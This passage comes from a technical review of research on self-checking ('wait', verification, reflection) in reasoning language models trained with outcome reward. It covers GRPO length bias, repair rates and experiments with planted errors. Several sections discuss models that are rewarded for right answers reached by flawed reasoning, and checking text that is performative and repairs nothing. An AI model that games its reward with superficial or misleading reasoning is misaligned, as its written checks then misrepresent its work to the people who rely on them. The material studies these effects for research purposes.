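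$$\frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

for correct and incorrect reasoning respectively. The theorem assumes that $\alpha > \beta$, which Wen and colleagues call logical coherence, and that the group contains both right and wrong answers. Correct reasoning then has a positive expected advantage and incorrect reasoning a negative one. For example, if 40% of rollouts reason correctly, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the expected advantages are about +0.84 and −0.56. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes correct reasoning steadily more common.

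They acknowledge that logical coherence may fail. A base model can have biases that lead to right answers for wrong reasons, and training may then reinforce those biases. In one of their examples, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, which the problem does not state, and still reached the correct answer of 480. Outcome reward would give this solution full credit.

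The assumption can also hold on average while individual flawed solutions still earn rewards. Once nearly every rollout on a question has the right answer, the reward no longer separates good reasoning from bad. Wen and colleagues saw signs of this in a model they trained. After 180 steps, most of the easier training questions had success rates near 100%, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Checks that are useless on easy questions could survive for the same reason.

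A more basic objection is that a positive expected advantage does not guarantee an increase in frequency. If a model checks only after tidy solutions, which are usually right, its rollouts with a check have a higher average reward even when the checks never change the answer. The theorem's inequality then holds with "contains a check" in place of "reasons correctly", but the expected update towards checking is still zero. Wen and colleagues make a similar substitution, replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why responses grow during training. For training to favour a single ingredient of reasoning, such as length or checking, that ingredient must itself raise the reward, and their theorem does not establish that it does.

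Their experiments suggest that outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning improved the quality of reasoning. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained this way, and measured the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts had both a right answer and correct reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations, the trained model stayed ahead for every $K$ up to 1,024. When only the answer counted, the base model caught up as $K$ grew. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

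A smaller language model judged whether the reasoning was correct. The team ran this judge three times on each solution and reviewed some difficult cases by hand, but acknowledged that the judge makes mistakes. Even a perfect judge would not settle whether the checks catch errors, because a sound solution followed by an empty check is still logically accurate and complete.

Correct reasoning may also have little effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of task. They tested the reasoning's influence by cutting it short at successive points and measuring how likely the model already was to give its eventual answer. This influence fell on 19 of the tasks and rose reliably only where training improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where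 the reasoning had little influence after training and was too vague for another model to recover the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

These results count against the idea that outcome reward generally makes models depend on what they write. They are compatible with the narrower claim that outcome reward selects for reasoning where reasoning raises the score. If a model can learn to answer without writing out any steps, neither the steps nor a check on them would raise its score much.

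### What the view predicts

If outcome reward selects for useful checks, training should concentrate them where the model is unsure. In the net-gain formula, $p$ can stand for the chance that an answer is right given everything the model has written so far. Training should then favour checking after doubtful work and stopping after sound work, even on the same question, if the model can tell the two apart. Checks that sometimes change right answers to wrong ones should also become rarer on easy questions as training continues. If empty checks instead spread from hard questions to easy ones through shared parameters, they should persist on the easy ones.

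The view also predicts that models will detect errors better after training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found little evidence of this. They trained three Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models to solve mathematics problems with outcome reward, then asked them to judge solutions by another model. Judging accuracy rose from 45.6% to 46.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 64.5% to 68.8% for the 7-billion one, but fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the 3-billion one.

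A second test was closer to the checking a model does while solving a problem. The team used GPT-4.1 to turn Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning on 1,545 problems into partial solutions with inserted mistakes, which models then had to continue. Training on outcome reward only marginally improved how often they recovered and reached the right answer. This is stronger evidence against the prediction than the judging scores, although a model can also fail this test if it notices the mistake but can't fix it.

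## The view that checking text comes from pretraining and is lengthened by the training algorithm

Base models write some checking text even before reinforcement learning. The third view holds that they pick up this habit from pretraining text and that outcome reward changes only how often it appears, as Yin and colleagues concluded. People who hold this view also tend to separate growth in response length from growth in checking, and attribute part of the growth in length to a flaw in the training algorithm.

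### Checking text before any reward

In early 2025, Zeng, Huang and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek-R1-Zero procedure on a small scale with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They reported in a blog post that self-reflection emerged after a few training steps. Liu and colleagues gave an example question from that post to the base model, without further training, and found that it already corrected itself.

Liu and colleagues then gave 500 MATH questions to base models from several developers and sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures, which set how random the sampling is. The Qwen2.5 models reflected most, and reflection was more frequent at higher temperatures. The February 2025 post lists no reflection phrases for Llama-3.1-8B. In their March paper, the team used a different list of keywords and found that Llama models often wrote "think again". Whether a base model appears to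 reflect therefore depends partly on which words the researchers look for.

The March paper also covered DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one response about Pascal's triangle, this model breaks off with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gives a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. The stage direction reads like part of an online conversation, which fits the idea that the habit came from web text. In another response, the model writes "Aha!" to introduce a trigonometric identity but doesn't check anything.

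To reduce such false positives, Liu and colleagues left "wait" and "try again" out of their keyword list and counted a response only if GPT-4o-mini also judged it to be reflective. Used alone, the keyword search wrongly flagged "check again" in a description of a trial-and-error procedure, and GPT-4o-mini wrongly classified an ordinary step from 496 down to 492 as reflection.

Their final count is the number of questions for which at least one of eight responses contains reflection. This makes reflection look more common than it is in single responses. If each response had a 5% chance of containing reflection, about 34% of the questions would count.

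Zhu and colleagues measured single responses and found reflection in 0.6% of those from Qwen2.5-1.5B, or about three in 500. Reflection this rare is hard to study systematically, and the team also wanted to separate the capacity for it from general reasoning ability. They took reasoning by the model's distilled counterpart, cut it off just before the word "wait", and let the pretrained model continue. The pretrained model then produced reflection in 18.6% of cases.

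This shows that the pretrained model can recognise places where "wait" is a plausible next word. It is weaker evidence that the model can check reasoning, because the inserted text came from a model that was about to write "wait" and may have contained stylistic cues that any good text predictor would pick up. The experiment also did not test whether the inserted reasoning contained errors, or whether the pretrained model found them.

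### Steering the habit

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the habit in the model's internal activations. They collected the activations at tokens immediately before a reflection, then at matching tokens, such as full stops, that no reflection followed. The two sets formed separate clusters in the pretrained model as well as in the distilled one. The difference between their averages gives a direction $v$, and the team used it to alter an activation $h$ while the model was writing:

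$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v \rangle$$

The term $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far the activation already points along $v$. A positive $\alpha$ therefore magnifies an existing component of the activation, much as training does according to the third view.

Steering in this way raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and lengthened its average response from 1,294 tokens to 2,671. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 27.5% to 36.9% with only about a fifth more text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model did slightly worse, by less than the measurement error.

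The gains on mathematics suggest that the pretrained models had abilities they rarely used, but they do not show that checking produced the gains. Changing an activation throughout a response can also make a model work in smaller steps or try to solve a problem it would otherwise have guessed at, and the accuracy figures do not separate these effects from the effect of checking. Counting how many wrong first answers the steered model corrected would help separate them.

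More reflection after reinforcement learning was not reliably associated with better answers either. Liu and colleagues picked the questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected in at least one of eight trials, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Since each comparison stays within one question, the result can't be due to harder questions prompting more checking. But the model could be checking more in attempts that are already going badly, which would hide a benefit. Liu and colleagues also allow that reflection may have helped the model explore during training, which this comparison would not detect.

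### Ten base models

If training only amplifies an inherited habit, models that start with different habits should change in different ways. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train each of ten base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with no reward for format. Because they considered reflection keywords a poor guide to actual behaviour, they had GPT-4o identify which responses to a set of olympiad problems contained verification, backtracking and two other behaviours.

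Accuracy rose for all ten models and response length for nine. Verification followed a different pattern:

| Base model | Response length | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | Rose | With backtracking, from almost 0% to about 50% of responses |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B | Rose | Rose about three- to fourfold from a low level |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rose | Rose noticeably, but less than the setting of subgoals |
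| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B | Rose slowly | Already common, changed little |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Rose erratically | Stayed low |

The larger Qwen models fit the third view well. They checked their work before training, and training made their responses longer and more accurate without making checks much more common. Response length can be a misleading measure, however, since the long responses from Mistral-7B-v0.1 were incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

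Checking in Mistral-Small-24B is harder to explain as inherited from pretraining, because it goes from almost none of the responses to half of them and so looks new. Zeng and colleagues describe it as reflection emerging "from scratch". They give an example in which the trained model substitutes a solution back into the original expression, finds that it fails a condition, tries another possibility and reaches the right answer. The base model's response to the same problem contains no such corrective check.

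Training may be able to amplify checking even from a starting rate of almost 0%. The team sampled eight rollouts per problem, so one pass through 8,000 problems produces 64,000 rollouts. A behaviour that appears in one rollout in a thousand would appear 64 times in that pass, and training could reinforce it whenever it led to a right answer. The Mistral result therefore shows that a model need not check often before training can make checking common, though the habit may still have to exist in some form.

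Another of the team's experiments suggests that the starting point matters a good deal. The team fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, verification and backtracking did not reach the levels seen when reinforcement learning started from the base model. After 500 steps, verification declined in the later part of reinforcement learning. Roughly the reverse happened in the priming experiments, where imitating solutions that contained backtracking helped a Llama model improve. In both cases, the model's earlier habits changed the result while the reward stayed the same.

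### How GRPO's length bias works

Response length rose in most of these runs, as it had for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and many readers took this as a sign that the models had learned to reflect. Liu and colleagues proposed another cause, the way GRPO weights tokens. In its common form, GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the update by its length, so a token in a rollout of $L$ tokens has weight $A/L$, where $A$ is the rollout's advantage.

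Take a group of five rollouts, three right and two wrong, with advantages of +0.82 and −1.22. The weight on each token is then:

| Rollout | 100 tokens long | 200 tokens long |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.0082 | +0.0041 |
| Wrong answer | −0.0122 | −0.0061 |

A 200-token answer gets half as much reinforcement per token as a 100-token answer if both are right, and half as much penalty per token if both are wrong. Training therefore favours shorter answers among the right ones and longer answers among the wrong ones.

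Suppose a model has given its answer after 100 tokens, and either stops or adds 100 tokens of checking that change nothing. Training reinforces stopping twice as strongly as checking if the answer is right, and discourages stopping twice as strongly as checking if the answer is wrong. This bias makes the model less likely to check after right answers and more likely to check after wrong ones, so it cannot by itself explain extra checks after right answers.

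The bias may not lengthen responses overall if the model has no information about whether its answer is right. The updates after right and wrong answers then act on the same choice between stopping and checking. In the example, the three right rollouts push towards stopping with a combined strength of 3 × 0.0041, and the two wrong ones push towards checking with 2 × 0.0061. Both come to about 0.012, so they cancel. The same happens in other groups, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. The bias can lengthen wrong answers only if something in the earlier text, such as a muddled derivation, correlates with failure. Average length can then rise, since a failing response can run on until it reaches the length limit, while a successful one can't get much shorter than the solution.

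Liu and colleagues found the same bias in implementations of PPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. All five of the widely used open-source implementations they inspected divided by response length, even though PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the practice over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every stretch of text has the same length.

### Removing the bias

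Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of the rollout's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. For example, if 15 rollouts out of 16 are right, the remaining one has an advantage of −3.87 under GRPO and −0.94 under Dr. GRPO.

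They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, reward and response length rose together in both runs. When reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On the test benchmarks, wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. They also trained a Llama model that they had further pretrained on mathematics. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which others had interpreted as emerging reflection. Dr. GRPO largely removed the growth in length.

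Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, also found that the bias does little for accuracy. They trained a small distilled model on either only its right responses or only its wrong ones. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model trained only on wrong responses scored 35.0% with the bias and 33.2% without it, while the model trained only on right responses scored 34.0% with it and 33.7% without it. The original model scored 28.8%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the bias.

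Samineni and colleagues measured the lengths of right and wrong answers separately during a GRPO run on the Countdown number puzzle. The wrong answers first got shorter, then much longer, while the right ones grew only slightly. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate only its right answers, neither kind grew much. This agrees with the predicted direction of the bias, but the imitation run also dropped the penalty on wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the normalisation. Dr. GRPO is a cleaner test because it keeps the penalty and removes only the normalisation.

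### What longer responses are evidence of

The correction removes only part of the growth in length. Under Dr. GRPO, length still rose for as long as the reward was climbing. Zeng and colleagues used a version of GRPO that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group is scaled equally, regardless of its rollout's length. Responses still got longer for nine of their ten models. The per-response bias can exaggerate growth in length, but models also write more for other reasons, which may include useful checking.

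The bias alone also poorly explains the lengths that Liu and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Right answers averaged 621 characters in the base model and 4,965 after training, while wrong answers went from 1,039 to 8,206. Both became about eight times as long, although the bias should have lengthened the wrong answers and held back the right ones. The comparison is imperfect because the right answers after training include longer solutions to harder questions that the base model had failed. The model could also have learned to write more on failed attempts and carried that habit over to successful ones through shared parameters. Even so, an eightfold increase in the length of right answers is hard to attribute to a bias that favors shorter ones.

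Response length can also change for reasons unrelated to the bias or to checking. In their early replication, Zeng and colleagues saw responses get shorter at first because the base model had been writing both a verbal solution and program code, and training quickly discouraged this. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a similar set of problems, length fell for about 1,700 updates and then rose, but the number of reflection keywords did not follow the same pattern. Growing length is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to check its work, and the direct counts by Zeng and colleagues are more useful.

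Counts of checking text are also hard to interpret because the base model's behaviour depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 33.0% of MATH-500 with the template its developers recommend and 61.8% when given only the question. Their trained version solved 74.2%, a gain of 41 percentage points over the first figure but 12 over the second. An unsuitable prompt could likewise make the count of checking text before training too low, so some of what appears to emerge during training may be behaviour that the prompt had suppressed.

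### Amplification as an effect of training

Even if the third view is right that checking text comes from pretraining, amplifying the habit is still an effect of reinforcement learning. If a base model almost never verifies its work and the trained model does so in half of its responses, then nearly all of the trained model's checks are there because of that training. The habit's origin does not explain why it became more common while others faded. Explaining that requires either the selection view, in which checks became more common because they repaired answers, or one of the mechanisms by which empty checks can spread. The third view is compatible with both.

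The pretraining view does add a reason to expect that some inherited checks are empty. Authors usually remove their mistakes before they publish a worked solution, so the checks in published solutions nearly always succeed. A base model trained on such text may learn that "let me verify" comes before a confirmation, whether or not the work is correct. Forum threads and marked homework would counter this because they include checks that find mistakes, but nobody has measured the proportions of each kind of text. Some of the checking in the Qwen2.5 base models could also be copied from text that other trained models wrote. According to Zeng and colleagues, the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 included a large amount of synthetic text, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the mathematical versions were trained on questions joined to their answers.

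Only the strong form of the third view makes a distinct prediction. It holds that training changes the number of checks but not their quality, so a single check by the trained model should catch a planted error no more often than a single check by the base model. On the selection view, it should catch one more often. Existing comparisons mostly count how many responses contain a check or how many problems a model solves, which doesn't show how often a single check catches an error. The closest evidence is the finding by Chen, Wang and colleagues that outcome reward only marginally improved recovery from inserted mistakes. This favours the strong form, but they began with an instruction-tuned model, which had already learned from more than pretraining text.

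## How often checking corrects a wrong answer

To measure what checks accomplish, Kang and colleagues recorded each answer a model proposed as it worked and counted how many wrong ones became right. They found that over 90% of checks were confirmatory. A model whose first answers are mostly right should mostly confirm them, so that figure does not show that checking is useless. The share of wrong first answers that checking repairs is more informative, and it can be calculated from the numbers in their appendix.

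### Counting candidate answers

The team collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models, four trained with reinforcement learning and four by distillation. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the easier AMC competition, OlympiadBench and MATH-500. More than half of the rollouts were on AIME questions, because each of the 60 had 32 rollouts.

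A language model extracted the candidate answers by listing every line that stated an answer to the question or a value one trivial step away from it. A separate program then marked each candidate right or wrong. Human annotators reviewed 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%.

The study counts everything between one candidate answer and the next as a check. This definition is broad, because the extracting model was instructed to record an answer again each time the rollout restated it, so a line that only repeats "therefore the answer is 38" can add a confirmatory check to the count. The definition is also narrow in that it covers only what happens after the model has an answer. If a model notices an arithmetic slip halfway through its first solution, the correction counts towards first-answer accuracy.

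For most models, less than 2% of checks were corrective by this measure. Models generated between 16.8% and 47.8% of their tokens after the first candidate answer, but their final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than their first answers.

### What a perfect checker would score

Suppose a model produces 100 rollouts, 75 of which have a right first answer, and each rollout contains four candidate answers, roughly the average on AIME. Each rollout then has three checks after its first answer, or 300 in total. A perfect checker would correct the 25 wrong answers at the first check and confirm the right answer in the other 275. So 92% of its checks would be confirmatory, compared with 100% for a checker that never changed an answer.

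These two checkers look similar because "confirmatory" covers both right answers that stay right and wrong answers that stay wrong. The perfect checker confirms 275 answers, all of them right, while the useless checker confirms 225 right answers and 75 wrong ones.

The low share of corrective checks is stronger evidence against checking, but how strong depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of DeepSeek-R1, gave a right first answer in about 88% of its rollouts and made about 3.2 checks per rollout, so even with perfect checking, just under 4% of its checks would have been corrective. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave a right first answer in only 56% of its rollouts and made 2.2 checks per rollout, so the share with perfect checking would have been about 20%. A corrective share of 2% would therefore be about half the maximum for DeepSeek-R1-0528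 but only about a tenth of the maximum for the Qwen model.

Some of the remaining checks replaced one wrong answer with another. Kang and colleagues counted these as neither confirmatory nor corrective, but they may still have been responses to an error. The rate at which checks correct wrong answers can therefore understate how sensitive the checks are to errors.

### The share of wrong first answers that get repaired

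The appendix gives the accuracy of each model's first and final answers. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of first answers that were wrong gives a net repair rate, $\frac{(1-p)d - pf}{1-p}$. The true repair rate $d$ is at least this high, because right answers that checking spoils offset some of the repairs in the net rate.

| Model | Training | First answers right | Final answers right | Net repair, all five sets | Net repair, MATH-500 | Net repair, AIME 2024 |
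|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | Reinforcement learning | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reinforcement learning | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | Reinforcement learning | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 38% | −3% |
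| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 2% |

Most wrong first answers remained wrong after checking, which corrected, on net, about one in nine of them when averaged over the eight models. A good checker would correct far more, so the base-rate objection weakens the 90% figure but does not overturn the team's conclusion.

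The average combines very different results for easy and hard questions. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B started with 39 wrong answers and finished with 13, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 went from 24 to 8. On AIME 2024, no model had a net repair rate above 9%, and one lost slightly more correct answers than it gained. This is the opposite of what one would expect if empty checks were mainly a habit that spread from hard questions to easy ones. But wrong answers to easy questions are also easier to correct, since they may be slips that a second pass will fix, whereas a wrong AIME answer may come from an approach the model can't improve on.

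The models also proposed more answers on easier questions. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidates per rollout on MATH-500 and 4.3 on AIME 2024, and Kang and colleagues take this general pattern as a sign that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. Token counts give less clear evidence of a mismatch. After its first candidate, Qwen3-8B wrote more on the harder questions, about 3,700 tokens on AIME 2024 and 2,300 on MATH-500, though less in proportion to the length of the solution. Given the repair rates, the checks on MATH-500 were also useful.

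The models trained with reinforcement learning corrected 11% to 17% of their wrong answers overall. Three of the four distilled models corrected 7% or 8%, but the fourth, Qwen3-8B, had the highest rate of all the models. These results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning improves checking, because the models also differ in size, developer and starting point.

### Learning from rollouts with more checks

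Models learn well from text full of checks, which is puzzling if checks repair so little. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues cut rollouts off at the first, second and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, then fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on each resulting set. Every set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the fewest checks covered about twice as many questions as the one with the most.

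Models trained on Qwen3-8B rollouts with six candidate answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on rollouts with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and corrections of wrong first answers for only 0.3. With DeepSeek-R1 rollouts, the gain was 3.8 points, including 1.15 from corrections. The team suggests that the extra candidates teach a model several routes to the same answer, which helps it solve new problems on the first try.

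However, the training data gave the models little chance to learn correction. Every rollout had to end in the right answer and contain it more than six times, so most checks probably confirmed an answer that was already right. A second experiment therefore varied the share of training rollouts that contained a corrective check from 0% to 100%. After training, the team measured how often the models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one. The rate was between 5.0% and 5.9% for the Llama model and between 3.6% and 4.6% for the Qwen model. It showed no upward trend in either model as the share of corrective rollouts increased, so imitating corrections did not teach the models to correct themselves.

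Imitation differs from outcome reward, so the team also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 in the 32-billion one, while the gain from later checks grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. These small increases can understate an improvement in checking, because a model with better first answers has fewer wrong ones to repair. For example, if first-answer accuracy rose from 60% to 67.7% and the gain from checking rose from 3.0 to 3.1 points, the net share of wrong first answers repaired would rise from 7.5% to 9.6%. That change would still be small compared with the improvement in first answers.

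### Stopping at the first answer

Removing the checks tests their contribution more directly. Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when Qwen3-8B had produced a candidate answer, then ended the reasoning there. This cut token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5 points by which the model's final answers are normally more accurate than its first ones, which supports the view that the later text corrects wrong answers.

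A second classifier used only the question to predict whether a rollout was likely to contain a correction. When it predicted one, the model could continue to its third candidate. The saving fell to 24.5% and the loss to 2.9 points.

Kang and colleagues call the improvement from confirmatory checks marginal, but a few percentage points matter more when accuracy is already high. The 2.9-point loss in accuracy increased the number of wrong answers by about a fifth. On MATH-500, stopping at the first candidate answer more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%.

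### Why some checks repair nothing

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) found even fewer corrections when DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, checked their answers to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five of its failed answers, and in all five it changed only the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

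Formatting can also inflate other repair counts. If a scoring program rejects an answer because of its form, a later restatement can count as a repair even though the model found no mathematical error. Kang and colleagues reduced this problem by converting candidate answers to the required form before scoring them, but some of the repairs they counted may still be changes of form only.

The team sorted reasoning steps into 17 categories and found that most reflection went back over earlier work. Steps that explained why an attempt had failed were rare. In one such case, DeepSeek-R1 detected that it had calculated an area of 288 for a quadrilateral inside a triangle with an area of only 81. It traced the error to using coordinates from the drawing instead of the problem, and started again. Many other rollouts restarted without identifying the cause, so the same mistake could recur.

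To test whether better checks were possible, the team took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the response off after the first wrong answer, then used instructions and examples to prompt the model to look for causes, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 cases. So in many cases the models could find the right answer, but their ordinary checks didn't lead them to it.

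However, the team chose all 62 cases because the answer was wrong. The experiment therefore does not show how often the same prompt would make a right answer wrong, nor does it compare the prompt with simply asking the model to try again. If 90% of first answers were right, a prompt that corrected 69% of the wrong ones would improve overall accuracy only if it changed fewer than about 8% of the right ones to wrong.

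The team also tested a newer model, MiniMax-M2. Unlike the earlier models, it monitored itself more often in correct responses than in incorrect ones, but it still rarely diagnosed the cause of an error. This might mean that its checks work better, or only that it checks more when its work is going well.

Models can repeat a mistake even when a prompt asks them to explain it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions that met a set of rules, then had each model reflect on the ones that failed and try again. The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Of the retries that failed, 85% broke the same kind of rule as before, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The models had been told which items failed, so the difficulty was in fixing the errors rather than noticing them. The scores depend on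 language-model judges that agreed only moderately with human judges.

### Planting errors

The number of errors a model corrects depends on which errors it makes. To control for this, researchers plant an error in the model's work and let it continue.

In *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), the same error appears in two places. In one condition it is part of the user's message, and in the other it is part of the model's own unfinished response. Tsui then measures a "blind spot":

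$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the error in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error seems to be its own rather than the user's. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, the blind spot is 75%. The errors range from wrong totals in trivial sums to mistakes in longer mathematical solutions. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, so the models often left errors uncorrected in what looked like their own work when they could correct them in the user's.

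Reasoning models had small blind spots, and in some cases negative ones. The next table shows how often several models reached the right answer after an error in their own response, and what happened when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the non-reasoning version.

| Models compared | Non-reasoning version | Non-reasoning version with "Wait" | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
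| phi-4 and phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking off and on | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that checking text in reasoning models is generally performative. The reasoning versions recovered from most of the planted errors. But adding the single word "wait" brought the non-reasoning versions close to the same level, which suggests that they already had much of the ability to correct errors and rarely used it. Reasoning training may mostly add a tendency to write "wait".

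It is less clear whether outcome reward is responsible. Each of the two Qwen3 rows compares a single model in two modes, so neither shows the effect of training. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 learned only by imitation, yet they also had much smaller blind spots than comparable Llama models. The 8-billion-parameter distilled model had a blind spot of 13% on school arithmetic problems, compared with 97% for the ordinary Llama version. Tsui then fine-tuned that Llama version on just 5,306 reasoning traces and reduced its average blind spot by 76%. By contrast, when Chen, Wang and colleagues trained models with outcome reward and no such imitation, recovery from planted errors improved only marginally.

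A model with a small blind spot can still fail to correct most errors. On one set of realistic mistakes, the 8-billion-parameter distilled model had almost no blind spot but reached the right answer only 49% of the time in either condition.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) found that instructing a model to correct itself in the middle of its reasoning did not reliably redirect that reasoning, but the same instruction in a new user message could. This fits Tsui's finding that models treat errors differently depending on who seems to have written them.

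### Does the checking text respond to the error?

Tsui scored only whether the final answer was right, so we can't tell from the scores whether the checking changed. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) comes closer to the direct test of sensitivity. The researchers took correct reasoning by nine reasoning models, cut it off at five points, and added a step written by another language model. The step was correct in one version and contained faulty arithmetic or logic in another. The original model then continued from each version eight times.

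The models nearly always recovered, meaning that most of the eight continuations reached the right answer. The smallest model recovered least often, and errors near the start reduced recovery the most.

A classifier also labeled about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning as expressing doubt. The share rose after every kind of inserted step, but less after harmless steps than after wrong or irrelevant ones. It returned to normal within about five sentences. In one example, a 14-billion-parameter model responded to a correct step with "Wait, actually, that's correct" and gave a reason. After a false claim about multiplying by 9, it wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem's actual condition.

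The length of the reasoning changed in a similar way. For eight of the nine models, a correct step changed the length by −0.3% to +14%, while a wrong one added 9% to 32%. Each of the eight wrote more after the wrong step than after the correct one. The same language model wrote both kinds of step, so unfamiliar style alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and the checking was therefore at least partly sensitive to the error.

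The researchers also paraphrased the reasoning to test the effect of expressing less doubt. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. Their accuracy dropped more consistently than after any of the planted errors. This suggests that expressing doubt helps, though the paraphrasing may have removed other useful features.

The test was fairly easy. All nine models had already solved the mathematics questions, so they had the knowledge to recover, and the added step was a single mistake in otherwise sound work. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of outcome reward, because several of the models learned by distillation.

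In a separate test on finished solutions, reasoning models were generally better than other models at finding the first wrong step, but not on every task. The reasoning-trained version of Qwen3-30B-A3B found the error in 51% of word-sorting solutions, compared with 3% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. On multi-step arithmetic, both versions found it in about 76% of solutions.

### Recovery without a written correction

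A model can also recover from a planted error without writing any correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models and scored the conclusion of the reasoning separately from the final answer that follows it.

On school arithmetic problems, the three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected the error in their reasoning less than 6% of the time. In another 55% to 78% of cases, the reasoning ended with the wrong result but the final answer was right. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its reasoning in 43% of cases on the arithmetic problems and 82% on MATH-500.

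A right final answer after a planted error is therefore not enough to show that the model caught the error in its checking text. Some recoveries in the other experiments may also have been silent. Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers or solved the problems again from scratch, but the pattern persisted on new problems and when they hid the question.

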